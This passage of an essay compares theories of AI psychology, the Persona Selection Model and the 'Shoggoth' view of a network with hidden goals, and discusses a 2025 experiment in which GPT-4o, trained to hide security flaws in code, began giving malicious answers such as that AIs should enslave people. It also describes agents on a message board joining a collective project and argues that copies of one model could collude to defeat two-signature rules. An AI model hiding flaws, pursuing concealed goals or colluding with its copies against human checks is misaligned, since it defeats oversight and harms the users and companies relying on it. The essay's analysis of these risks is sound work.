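Machines now seem less likely to misunderstand people than Sotala thought. Language models learn from an enormous record of what people say and do, and the persuasion experiments suggest that they can use it well. It may therefore be mostly people who misunderstand machines. Sotala also worried that if machines can easily modify themselves, whatever people learn about them may soon be out of date. This is already happening in a milder form, since companies replace their models every few months.

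The Persona Selection Model, which Pierucci and colleagues attribute to Marks, Lindsey and Olah, is a more hopeful theory. According to this theory, a language model first learns from text to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users talk to. If this is right, people can understand the assistant's beliefs, habits and goals in roughly human terms, because it is a character built from human writing. Its developers can ask what sort of person would behave in the way that training rewards.

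An experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues in 2025 fits this theory. They trained GPT-4o to put security flaws in code without telling the user. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, including that AIs should enslave people. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security. People make a similar inference about character when they conclude that a builder who secretly uses bad concrete is probably dishonest about other things too. Still, such a result is much easier to explain afterwards than to predict.

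The rival theory is called the Shoggoth view, after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. On this view, the underlying network has its own goals and only plays the part of the assistant. Marks and colleagues treat it as one end of a range of possibilities, and say that the psychology behind the act could be "alien or inscrutable". The two theories may predict the same behaviour in ordinary conversations. Their predictions would differ when the network had something to gain by dropping the act, but that is hard to test safely.

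The Hugging Face agents expressed excitement at finding each other, did favours, gave in to pressure and joined a project because everyone else was working on it. More than 90% of 533 agents that had been active on the message board before the attack quickly took part. This behaviour is easy to understand in human terms, as the Persona Selection Model would predict. But a network that only imitated people would write similar things, so the case doesn't settle whether machine intelligence is different in kind from human intelligence.

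Assistants may not be safe even if the Persona Selection Model is right. The people in the training text include liars, fanatics and loyal followers of bad leaders, as well as kind doctors. A model that learned from them could pick up their failings along with their knowledge, so some of the risk may come from machines being too much like us.

Familiar failings are easier to recognise, and people have had centuries to develop protections against them, such as audits, laws and rules that require two signatures on a large payment. But many of these protections depend on wrongdoers fearing punishment and finding it hard to recruit accomplices. An agent that will end its own run to benefit other agents has little to fear from being switched off, and its copies may need little persuading to help it. A two-signature rule gives a company little protection if both signatures come from the same model.
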